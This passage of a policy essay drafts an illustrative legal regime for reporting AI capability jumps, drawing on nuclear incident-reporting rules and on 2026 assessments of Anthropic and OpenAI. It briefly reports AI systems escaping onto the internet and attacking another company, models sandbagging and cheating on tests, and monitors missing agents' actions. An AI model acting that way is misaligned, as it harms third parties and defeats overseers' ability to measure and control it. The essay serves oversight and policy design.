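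All of these people accepted that research had sped up by roughly the same amount, but they disagreed about whether the speedup crossed a threshold. If the duty to report began only when the developer decided that it had, the report could have been delayed for months.

A drafter could reduce the delay by requiring a report once a developer can no longer rule out that its model has crossed a threshold, without waiting for proof that it has. Such reports can be quick. In 2026, OpenAI publicly announced that it had concluded "last night" that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a new model.

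The stricter test, which requires that a model has actually crossed the threshold, leaves more room for dispute. In July, Fortune (2026) reported a disagreement over whether OpenAI had passed its Critical level for cybersecurity. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said one of OpenAI's models had escaped onto the internet and attacked another company, and that OpenAI needed to explain itself if this did not count. Another expert thought the threshold might require a more severe kind of vulnerability.

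A weakness of the "cannot rule out" version is that ruling out a capability gets harder as models improve. Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that its assessments had become "more subjective than we would like". Its models had reached the top of most of its tests for autonomous work, so METR found that it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. In May, METR (2026) judged that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. If a developer is permanently unable to rule out a capability, this trigger produces only one report, however fast the models improve afterwards.

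A company can also change its own threshold. In April 2026 Anthropic reworded its definition to make clear that doubling referred to AI progress, not researchers' productivity. It called this a clarification, and the new wording is more precise. But Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects any leading developer to modify or sidestep a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. A legal duty to report would give companies more reason to do this, since those with high or vague thresholds would have to file fewer reports. The law could require developers to keep reporting under the old wording for a year after any change.

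Even thresholds set in good faith differ between companies, so a regulator could not easily compare the reports. The NRC had the same problem when definitions varied by plant, before it adopted a national list in 1983. Outside checking is also uneven. The critique of OpenAI's threshold found that the company had named outside evaluators for biology and cybersecurity in its GPT-5.5 documentation, but none for self-improvement. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April revision, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

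### A rise faster than a stated rate

A rate trigger could use one index for every company, which would remove the problem of private definitions. The law would have to specify the index, the baseline period and the formula, because the result can depend heavily on all three.

METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic. Its staff studied internal test results and data on computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the analysts treat the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. A developer subject to a "double the baseline" rule could therefore defend either reporting the change or not reporting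 it.

The choice of baseline period matters as much. Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, found that the best score began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. If the law used the years before that date as its baseline, ordinary progress since then would nearly count as a doubling. If it used the years after, a doubling would require about 3.8 times the older rate. METR's baseline was March 2024 to October 2025. AP (2026) reported the finding using a different baseline, "a year ago".

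Rate triggers also need to include unreleased models. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone looking only at public models could still argue that Anthropic had made one large step and otherwise kept to its usual pace. The internal models make that hard to maintain. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

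For a single new model, measurement error can be larger than the gain. Epoch AI scored Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0, with an uncertainty range of 151.5 to 158.4, so a successor that scored three points higher might not be better. The result can also depend on the required success rate. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend at a 50% success rate, though within the margin of error, and on the trend or slightly below it at 80%.

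The simplest way to avoid a rate trigger is to split the gain across several versions. If the law required a report when a new version completed ten more exercises than the last one, the company could save five intermediate versions between March and April, each completing about five more exercises than the one before, and never owe a report. Measuring the rise over a fixed period, such as three months, would prevent this.

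### The share of research led by AI

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes tracking how much of the company's research and development AI performs. It estimates that Claude led 26% of this work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate uses ratings from the company's own models.

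These figures show how level and rate triggers can give different results. The table fills in the intervening months with two paths, both starting from 1%. The paths are assumptions made for the arithmetic, not Anthropic's monthly record.

| Month in 2026 | Steady rise | Compounding rise |
|---|---|---|
| February | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| March | 5.2% | 1.7% |
| April | 9.3% | 3.0% |
| May | 13.5% | 5.1% |
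| June | 17.7% | 8.8% |
| July | 21.8% | 15.1% |
| August | 26.0% | 26.0% |

Suppose the law required a report whenever the share rose by five points in a month. On the steady path it rises by about 4.2 points each month, so the company would never report, even though AI went from leading almost none of the research to leading a quarter of it. Level triggers at 10% and 25% would require reports in May and August.

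On the compounding path, the monthly rise exceeds five points in July and August, so the rate trigger would work, but no sooner than the 10% level, which the company would also pass in July. A trigger of ten points over three months would work better than the monthly one, because it would be met in May on the steady path and in July on the compounding path.

The monthly trigger is also more vulnerable to error than a level trigger, because it compares two estimates instead of using one. If each month's estimate had a standard error of three points, the difference between two of them would have a standard error of about 4.2 points, as large as the real rise. On the steady path, errors would push the measured rise past five points in about two months out of five.

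The law would need a series of level triggers, because a company that passes 25% has nothing more to report until it reaches the next level. The levels should also start low, because AI could speed up research substantially before it fully automates the work. In its May 2026 review, METR criticised Anthropic for overlooking this possibility.

Defining "led" is harder. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, about three times the share of research that Claude led in August. Both figures can be right, because writing code to someone else's plan isn't leading the project. But a company close to a 25% trigger could ask a researcher to sign off on each plan and then record the work as human-led, much as a nuclear licensee can describe a failed pump as degraded but operable. An inspector would need to review a sample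 of the projects as well as the total.

A regulator also can't easily convert the share, or staff reports of higher productivity, into a rate of AI progress. Anthropic estimated in spring 2026 that AI would have to raise productivity by roughly ten times more than it had observed to double overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this far too high and guesses that making staff five times faster would be enough. Because expert estimates differ this much, the law should use the share as a reason to ask questions, not as a measure of danger.

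### First internal use of a much stronger system

A developer has to give its staff access to a new system before they can use it, and access leaves records. In the opening example, an inspector could use those records to find the day the company's engineers began using the April version on its code and servers, without deciding how dangerous the model was.

Anthropic has voluntarily committed to publishing a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those it has already analysed publicly. Any internal model that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research will count. The 30 days start when the company makes its determination, not when it first uses the model, so it could take weeks to decide and still keep its commitment.

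A law could start from the first time anyone uses the system for work other than testing it. This would prevent a company from calling six months of ordinary programming a trial. The law would also have to replace "well beyond the public one" with a number, such as completing ten more of 50 exercises than the company's best public model. If the public model completes two, the April version easily qualifies.

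Measuring a jump against a company's public model would give the company an incentive to avoid a report by releasing a stronger model sooner. Measuring against the strongest system the company has already reported would remove that incentive. The company would also have to add up small improvements since its last report, so it could not avoid reporting by replacing its internal model every week.

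Outsiders can examine internal use if developers give them access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside their companies. The main weakness of a trigger based on internal use is that it misses a powerful model that nobody uses. Someone could still steal that model, so this trigger needs to work alongside one based on test results.

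### False alarms and retests

Suppose a developer runs 40 tests every month and must report any large rise. Each test has a 1% chance of a spurious jump, meaning a rise that looks reportable but isn't real, perhaps because the model guessed well. If the errors are independent:

- the developer makes 40 × 12 × 0.01 = 4.8 false reports a year, or about five;
- the chance of at least one false report in any month is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about one in three.

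If the developer files five false reports a year and its models also make two genuine jumps, fewer than a third of its reports are genuine. At the roughly $2,200 per call implied by the NRC's figures, the false reports would cost about $11,000 a year, though AI reports might take more work. The greater danger is that officials stop reading the reports carefully.

Now suppose the developer must repeat the test before reporting, which takes three days. A false report then requires two errors in a row, which has a chance of one in 10,000 per test, so the developer would make a false report about every 21 years. If the retest confirms 90% of real jumps, the regulator receives 1.8 genuine reports a year instead of two, and about 97% of all the reports it receives are genuine. Each genuine report arrives three days later, and the jumps that fail the retest go unreported at least until the next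 month's tests.

This improvement depends on the second error being independent of the first. Lucky guesses seldom repeat, but the model would get the same false score again if the answers to the exercises had leaked into its training data or the marking software was passing failed attempts. If half of all spurious jumps had causes like these, the retest would still leave about 2.4 false reports a year. The retest should therefore use new exercises, and someone should read a sample of the answers.

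The rule should also allow only one retest. Otherwise a developer could avoid reporting by retesting until it got a low score.

### The missing baseline

The main objection to copying the nuclear rules is that an AI system, unlike a reactor, has no licensed design to depart from. The 300 failed fuel rods stood out because engineers had projected no more than 12. AI developers train a model and then find out what it can do, so critics can reasonably ask what a "jump" departs from.

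The developer could file a forecast before each new version finishes training, stating the highest score it considers realistic on every required test. Any result above that score would be reportable. If the company in the example had forecast that the April version would complete at most eight exercises, the score of 31 would require a report without any argument over the word "significant".

Developers already make predictions of this sort. Anthropic gave METR internal material that included forecasts of a future model's metrics, according to METR's account of its access, which Mowshowitz quotes. It is unclear whether such forecasts are good enough, and made honestly enough, to support a legal duty.

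Capability forecasts have limited accuracy. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be at the end of that stage. But it doesn't reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A developer could forecast the loss correctly and still be surprised by the finished model's hacking ability.

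Anthropic has run into this difficulty. An early version of its policy required tests designed to leave a safety margin for a sixfold increase in scale. In 2024 the company admitted that it couldn't confidently predict that margin with its techniques and had relied on observation and rough estimates. Outside experts have also guessed wrong. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below the doubling that METR found.

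The rule still serves its purpose when a forecast is wrong, because the regulator most needs to hear about results the developer didn't expect. Frequent errors would matter more, since they would bring back the false-alarm problem.

Deliberately high forecasts are a greater threat. A company that forecast "at most 49 out of 50" every month would almost never have to report. A regulator could try to catch this by requiring each forecast limit to have a 1% chance of being too low. An honest developer making 480 forecasts a year should then exceed about five limits. If the results were independent, its chance of exceeding none would be less than 1%, so a year in which it exceeded none would be suspicious.

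The results are far from independent, because one model takes all 40 tests in a month. In the extreme case, all 40 scores rise or fall together, so the developer is effectively making 12 forecasts a year, and an honest developer has an 89% chance of a year without surprises. The regulator might need many years of data to tell honest forecasts from padded ones. It would learn more by comparing the filed forecast with the one managers used to plan staffing and product launches, and by treating a false filing as an offence, as the NRC does with inaccurate information.

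Comparing results with forecasts also fails to catch a jump that the developer expected. If the company had predicted a score of 25 to 35, the result of 31 would not be a surprise, but the model would be just as dangerous. To cover this case, the law could add a level trigger for the forecast itself. A company that expected to pass 25 exercises would then have to tell the regulator before it finished training, earlier than any test could give warning.

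The reply therefore answers only part of the objection. A plant's safety analysis shows which conditions the plant can withstand, while a forecast shows only what the developer expects. The forecast is closer to the purchase document under Part 21. A valve stem that doesn't match its purchase order needs an evaluation, but the mismatch alone doesn't show that anyone is in danger. For AI, a filed forecast can be a good enough baseline for deciding when a first report is due, but the regulator can't use it to judge how serious the jump is.

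### Tests that understate ability

All the triggers based on tests depend on the score reflecting what the model can do, but a score can be too low because the testers did not try hard enough. Anthropic found in its 2024 review that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it believed the risk of substantially underestimating its models was low.

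Extra attempts can greatly raise a model's chance of success. A model with a 10% chance of breaking into a network on one try has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries. An attacker who can keep trying cares about the second number. A developer that reports only the first could stay below a reporting threshold without falsifying anything, so the law should fix the number of attempts and require testers to use the same methods as the company's own engineers.

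Easy tests cause a different problem. If a model completes all 50 exercises, its successor could be far more capable without scoring any higher. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from METR, warns that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. A regulator could require a developer to replace any test once a model completed, say, 80% of it. The developer would run the old and new tests on the same model to keep the series of scores continuous.

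Models might also underperform deliberately. When METR tested GPT-5 before its release in 2025, it used AI to review the model's written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), this helped establish that GPT-5 was unlikely to be holding back strategically. The review also found many cases of cheating, which can inflate scores. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions made METR more confident that the measured abilities weren't misleading. Both checks required information beyond the scores.

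Better testing can reveal a jump. Suppose the company retests the April version in May, with ten attempts per exercise, and the score rises from 31 to 44. The company now knows that the unchanged model is more capable than anyone thought. The law should treat this as a new finding, just as a licensee must report a hidden fault that dates from the plant's construction.

### Gains that come from new tools

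A developer can also make a system more capable without further training. The developer could give a model software for scanning networks, let it work for a day instead of an hour, or divide a task among a hundred copies. Suppose the March version completes 2 exercises on its own but 20 when engineers connect it to a new scanning program. For anyone defending a network, that is a jump of 18 exercises, even though the model hasn't changed.

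Triggers based on training computation or pretraining loss would miss it because neither changes, and a duty to test each new model wouldn't apply because there is no new model. The gap between insiders and the public can grow in this way even when both use the same model. Mowshowitz quotes Wildeford as saying that AI companies run their systems with something like 10,000 times the computing power that outside users do.

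The law should therefore require developers to measure the whole system, meaning the model, its tools, its permissions, and the time and computing power it can use. Developers would retest after a major change to any of these, and at fixed intervals to catch the combined effect of many small changes. They would also have to test the most powerful combination that their own staff use, because testing the model without its tools would measure a system that nobody in the company was running.

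## Setting the deadlines, contents and supplier duties of an AI report

The rule drafted here is an illustration that no legislature has considered, and a drafter could reasonably change any of its numbers. Like the nuclear rules, it requires a short first notice and a later written account. Any of three events triggers a report: an AI system reaches a listed level of ability, a system scores above the forecast the company filed, or the company first uses a much stronger system internally.

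### Matching each deadline to a possible response

The NRC set its deadlines by asking how soon it might have to act. The table applies the same test to AI findings.

| Deadline | What the company must report | What the recipient could do in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | A system that staff already use for real work has passed a listed level, or the company can no longer rule this out | Ask the company to restrict the system's access, and warn anyone who might have to defend against it |
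| 7 days | A system still confined to testing has passed a listed level, any system has beaten its forecast, or staff have begun using a system much stronger than the last one reported. Also an update on any 24-hour notice | Question the testers, watch a repeat test, and compare the result with other developers' reports |
| 30 days | A full written account of any of these findings | Look for causes that other developers might share, and decide whether to require more tests |
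| Every three months | All scores on required tests, including those that met no trigger | Check the forecasts and look for missing reports |

The shortest deadline depends on whether staff are using the model. A model that can edit the company's code could cause damage or affect its successor's training within days. Officials have more time if the model is confined to a test environment.

There is a good case for a 72-hour deadline instead of 24 hours. New York and Illinois already allow 72 hours for incidents, so companies would have one deadline to learn, and they could repeat a test before reporting the result. Under the 24-hour limit, a company has to report first and retract later if the repeat test doesn't confirm the result. A one-hour limit, like the NRC's, would make sense only if the recipient had staff on duty at night and the legal power to restrict a model, because an office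 that could only ask questions would gain little from hearing so soon.

The NRC's experience supports allowing 60 days for the written account, because licensees had to amend reports filed under its old 30-day limit. The illustrative rule still sets a 30-day limit, with supplements expected later, because a developer may have replaced the model by day 60.

### Starting the clock

A company shouldn't be able to delay a report by not running a test or not writing up the result. The illustrative rule therefore requires tests before first internal use, after any major change to a system's tools or computing power, and once a month. The clock starts at the earliest of these moments:

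- A required test produces a score, even if nobody has read it.
- An employee or contractor records a sign of the gain in any form, including a chat message.
- A required test falls due and the company doesn't run it. The company must then report as though the system had passed the listed level.

Starting the 24-hour clock when a test is scored is strict. If software scores a test at 3 a.m. on Saturday and nobody looks until Monday, the company has already missed the deadline. But if the clock started when someone opened the result, a company could delay it by waiting to look. An automatic alert to on-call staff costs little, so the strict rule seems reasonable for required tests. For voluntary experiments, it might lead researchers to avoid any test that could create a legal duty, so those results count only once someone notes the gain.

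The presumption about missed tests may also be too harsh when a computer fails on the day a test is due. A two-day grace period would cover most accidents without allowing much delay.

Incomplete data can also hide a capability gain. METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report found that the company's summary of a staff survey had counted one missing answer as a negative. With 16 respondents, each answer made up about 6% of the sample. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but in a test used to trigger reporting, one missing answer could determine whether the company must report. The rule should treat a missing result as unknown and require the company to list every test it abandoned.

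### Contents of the two reports

The first notice should tell an official what happened and whether anyone is exposed to it now. Explanations can wait for the written report.

| Subject | First notice | Written report |
|---|---|---|
| Result | The test, the score, the trigger and the forecast | Scores from every attempt, with the range of error |
| System | Its tools, permissions and computing power during the test | How it differs from the last system reported |
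| Use | How many staff use it, for what, and whether it can change code or train other models | A dated history of access, including access by outside firms |
| Cause | The suspected cause, if any | The cause, or a date for a supplement |
| Safeguards | The limits now in place | Whether they worked, and what the company has changed |
| Contact | Someone who understands the test and will answer the telephone at any hour | The officer responsible for the report's accuracy |

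The range of error matters most near a threshold. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that Anthropic would have told readers more in August 2026 by describing its research speedup as roughly two instead of less than two. A report that states only whether a result is above or below the threshold leaves out how close it was.

The rule requires companies to leave working methods of attack out of both reports, because anyone who stole the reports could use them. Officials would read those details on the company's premises instead. This could slow officials down when a model has found a serious weakness in widely used software, since the software's makers need the method to repair it. A drafter might reasonably allow encrypted transmission in such cases.

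### Retraction and review

A company may retract a notice without penalty if it gives its reasons in writing. The recipient can reject the reasons, and it keeps both the notice and the retraction. Retraction without penalty will encourage some careless reports, but a penalty would mostly discourage companies that are unsure, and officials need to hear from those companies early.

Eighteen months after the rule takes effect, the recipient must publish figures for each trigger: how many reports it received, how many companies retracted, and how many led it to act. These figures should be read in light of each trigger's purpose. Suppose five developers each file seven reports a year under one trigger, or about 52 by the review, and none leads to action. A common statistical rule of thumb puts the highest plausible rate of useful reports at three divided by the number of reports, or about 6%.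 That could justify dropping a trigger meant to supply routine information, but it is weak evidence against one meant for rare emergencies.

Triggers could instead expire automatically unless the recipient renewed them. The slow response to NEI's 2018 petition is a reason to do this, but a useful trigger might then lapse because officials were too busy to renew it. Automatic expiry would be safer for the seven-day triggers than for the 24-hour one.

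### A threshold passed on a Monday

Suppose the listed level for AI research is 20 out of 40 test projects, each about a week's work for a skilled researcher. On Tuesday 1 June 2027, a developer's new internal model completes 16. The next day, 60 engineers start using it to write code for training other models. Over the weekend, the company gives the system enough computing power to divide each project among 100 copies of the model. This is a major change, so the company must test again. At 10 a.m. on Monday 7 June, the system completes 26 projects, against a forecast of at most 18.

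| Latest date | What the company knows | What it sends |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 8 June, 10 a.m. | The score is 26, the system can change training code, and staff suspect that the extra copies caused the gain | First notice, covering both the listed level and the forecast |
| Monday 14 June | The system completed 24 out of 40 new projects in a repeat test | Seven-day update |
| Wednesday 7 July | A single copy scores 17, so the extra copies explain most of the gain. Staff don't know whether their monitoring software can follow 100 copies at once | Written report, promising a supplement on the monitoring |
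| Friday 6 August | The monitoring software missed some of the copies' actions, and the company has repaired it | Supplement |

The first notice is useful even though the cause is unconfirmed. On Tuesday an official could ask whether the 100-copy version needs permission to change training code. If the company withdrew that permission the same day, engineers could keep using the system for other work while testers reran the test. If the repeat score had been 15, the company could have retracted the notice and restored the permission.

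Under Part 21's slowest schedule, the time limits would start only when the company completed a document identifying the gain. If that took three weeks, until 28 June, and the company then used all the time allowed, it would first notify the regulator on 5 September, 90 days after the test. The written report would be due on 3 October, day 118. If the evaluation exceeded its time limit, the regulator would get an interim report on day 81.

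Developers can release major models less than 90 days apart. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a page that lists its evaluations, dates OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to 9 July 2026. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 followed about 12 weeks later, judging from the date Mowshowitz gives, and the company announced Claude Fable 5.2 in November. Three dates are too few to establish an average gap. Still, with a 90-day wait, the developer in the example could be selling the model, or using its successor, before the regulator heard of it.

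Faster research also makes a fixed deadline less strict. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports an estimate of about twice the historical rate, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times. At twice the historical rate, a 90-day delay allows as much progress as 180 days used to. Across METR's range, the equivalent is 117 to 270 days. The scheduled review should therefore reconsider the deadlines as well as the triggers.

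### Duties of AI suppliers

A supplier may learn of a problem before the developer does. As under Part 21, its duty to report should cover the problems it is likely to discover in its own work.

| Supplier | What it might discover | Whom it must warn |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | A model that it supplied has a fault, or an ability that earlier tests missed | Affected customers and the regulator |
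| Cloud host | Someone has copied a customer's model weights from its servers | The customer and the regulator |
| Evaluation firm | An error in its test made earlier scores too low | Everyone who relied on those scores, and the regulator |
| Maker of agent software, which lets models use tools and carry out tasks | An update lets models bypass a permission check | Affected customers and the regulator |

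Contracts would have to mention the duty so that it passed down the supply chain. The rule would not cover makers of ordinary programming tools, but a company that built such a tool into an agent would take on the duty for it. The cloud host would not have to read its customers' work to look for capability jumps, because doing so would give it access to rivals' secrets and customers might move to hosts in other countries.

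Some evaluation firms already have a voluntary version of this duty. AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum, requires evaluators to have a policy for disclosing the vulnerabilities they find. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, the nonprofit research lab Transluce gives developers advance notice of serious flaws when this is likely to reduce harm. The policy's category of security vulnerabilities covers only flaws with a specific and feasible technical fix. An unexpected ability to do AI research has no such fix, so a legal duty would have to be broader. It would also have to cover other companies that use the same test or model.

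Providers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can't list all their users. They would have to publish the warning, which might also alert people who want to exploit the fault. They could tell the regulator first and delay publication for a few days.

### A fault whose effect the provider cannot judge

A provider supplies a model that its customers use to grade the answers of other AI systems. On Monday 1 March 2027, the provider finds that its model has been rejecting 30% of correct long answers. One customer is an AI developer that uses the model to grade its own research tests. The provider doesn't know what scores the developer recorded or how long the answers were, and its contract bars it from checking.

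The developer's newest system scored 14 out of 40, below the trigger of 20. But if all the answers were long and the marking model accepted only 70% of the correct ones, the true score would be about 14 ÷ 0.7 = 20. The developer can check this by having people re-mark the answers.

The illustrative rule gives a provider two days to warn its customers and the regulator about a fault it can't evaluate. The customers then have seven days to check.

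| Step | Illustrative rule | Slowest route under Part 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Provider warns the developer | Wednesday 3 March, day 2 | Friday 7 May, day 67 |
| Developer finishes its check and finds a true score of 21 | Wednesday 10 March, day 9 | Tuesday 6 July, day 127 |
| Regulator hears of the true score | Thursday 11 March, day 10 | Thursday 15 July, day 136 |

For the last date in the middle column, we assume that the developer's staff already use the system, so the 24-hour deadline applies. For the Part 21 column, we assume that the provider spends 60 days trying to evaluate the fault before giving up, and that the developer documents the problem on the day the warning arrives.

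If a supplier tells the regulator about a fault at the same time as its customers, the regulator can follow up with a customer that doesn't reply, and warn developers that bought the same marking model through another company. The regulator would also receive some notices about faults that turn out not to matter. A drafter could reduce these by leaving the regulator out until a customer had checked the fault, as Part 21 does. The rule here keeps the early notice and limits the number of notices by covering only faults that could affect a required test, a safeguard or a listed ability.

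### Finding reports that companies did not make

An unreported capability jump should leave traces in test logs, access records, requests for computing power and staff messages. Someone has to compare those records with the reports the company filed. At nuclear plants, resident inspectors do much of this work. The closest equivalents in AI are the outside assessors whom Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting in 2026.

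Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access, and wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. Сизов (2026) describes the terms in a Ukrainian article, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and internal tools, and Anthropic encourages employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

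METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much a developer can still withhold from readers. The investigation took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, and METR accepted no payment. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which is broader than the categories Сизов describes. METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the investigators found most informative for their conclusions about risk. METR could still publish those conclusions and describe which kinds of evidence were missing, so readers know the evidence exists but can't check it.

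OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside the company for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes further terms. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but it can't request them merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can, however, disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

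Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot beginning in early December. Transluce staff will see at least one internal-only model but may not publish results about such models. This seriously limits capability reporting, because most jumps would first appear in models the public can't use. The unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people outside the company's management will see them, but the committee is not a government regulator.

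Some researchers told NPR that OpenAI's programme falls short of the "employee-like access" its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale said that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance.

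Access to chat messages could make an assessor measurably more likely to find evidence of an unreported jump. Suppose the jump leaves traces in six records, two of them chat messages, and the assessor reads a random fifth of all records. The chance of reading at least one trace is 1 − 0.8⁶, or 74%. Without access to chat, it is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. The real difference could be larger, because people often write in a message what they leave out of a formal log, as Dunn did at Babcock & Wilcox.

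Embedded assessors still have an advantage over outsiders who test a finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A capability jump inside a company would also usually appear before the final version.

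Critics also doubt the assessors' independence. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, that its authority lasts only as long as Anthropic allows, and that its people are too close to the industry. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. However, METR has published unwelcome findings, including its view that Anthropic may already have crossed its early warning threshold, which is evidence of its independence. But a company could end a voluntary arrangement in response to such findings.

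The illustrative rule therefore requires large developers to admit regulator-approved assessors and bars companies from dismissing them. If a report appears to be missing, the assessors must send the regulator an unredacted notice within two days, whatever they have agreed about publication. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also lists "responsible disclosure periods" among its protocols. Delaying publication can be sensible when a finding would help attackers, but that is no reason to delay a confidential notice to the regulator.

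### Whistleblowers and penalties

The illustrative rule goes further than California's law by protecting any employee, contractor or assessor who reasonably believes that the company failed to make a required report. An engineer shouldn't have to prove that the model is dangerous, since it is easier to compare a score with a trigger than to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Employees would contact the regulator directly because a company's rules on attestation might prevent an assessor from repeating what they said.

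Penalties that grow each day punish long delays, but they can also discourage a company from admitting one. Suppose the penalty is $100,000 a day, and managers realise 30 days after a deadline that they missed it. Reporting then would cost $3 million. If they stay silent and there is a one in ten chance that an inspector will discover the omission 200 days after the deadline, the expected penalty is only $2 million. Charging a tenth of the daily rate when a company reports its own mistake would reduce the cost of reporting on day 30 to $300,000. The full rate, and personal penalties for responsible officers, would apply to knowing concealment.

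### Who would receive the reports

A recipient needs the legal power to see the evidence. On 27 November 2026, Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the full METR report. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on 4 December because the redacted material was, White wrote, commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day under the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December and arguing that reasons for not publishing evidence don't justify keeping it from Parliament.

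Both have a point, and a law can deal with each. The illustrative rule gives the recipient every report unredacted, bars it from publishing trade secrets, and makes leaking them an offence. A legislative committee could ask the recipient for evidence, but it would be a poor place to send 24-hour notices because it isn't organised to respond to them.

Under existing US state laws, developers report to different offices in California, New York and Illinois. A single federal recipient could compare developers more easily, and developers would not have to file the same notice several times. But if that recipient lost its budget or independence, the reporting system could fail, so the states should also receive copies.

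The recipient would need more technical staff than an office that only files documents. Covering one duty post at all hours takes at least five people, because a week has 168 hours and some staff will be ill or on leave. Investigations would require additional staff. If five developers each had two genuine jumps a year, and each jump needed as much work as METR's study of Anthropic, the total would be about 275 person-weeks, or six full-time investigators. Most jumps would need less work, but staff would also have to check false alarms and supplier notices.

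A dozen specialists is a small number for a government to hire, but they could earn far more at the companies they would be questioning. Until the recipient has hired them, a drafter should probably relax the 24-hour limit to the next working day and require an on-call official for systems that are already causing harm.
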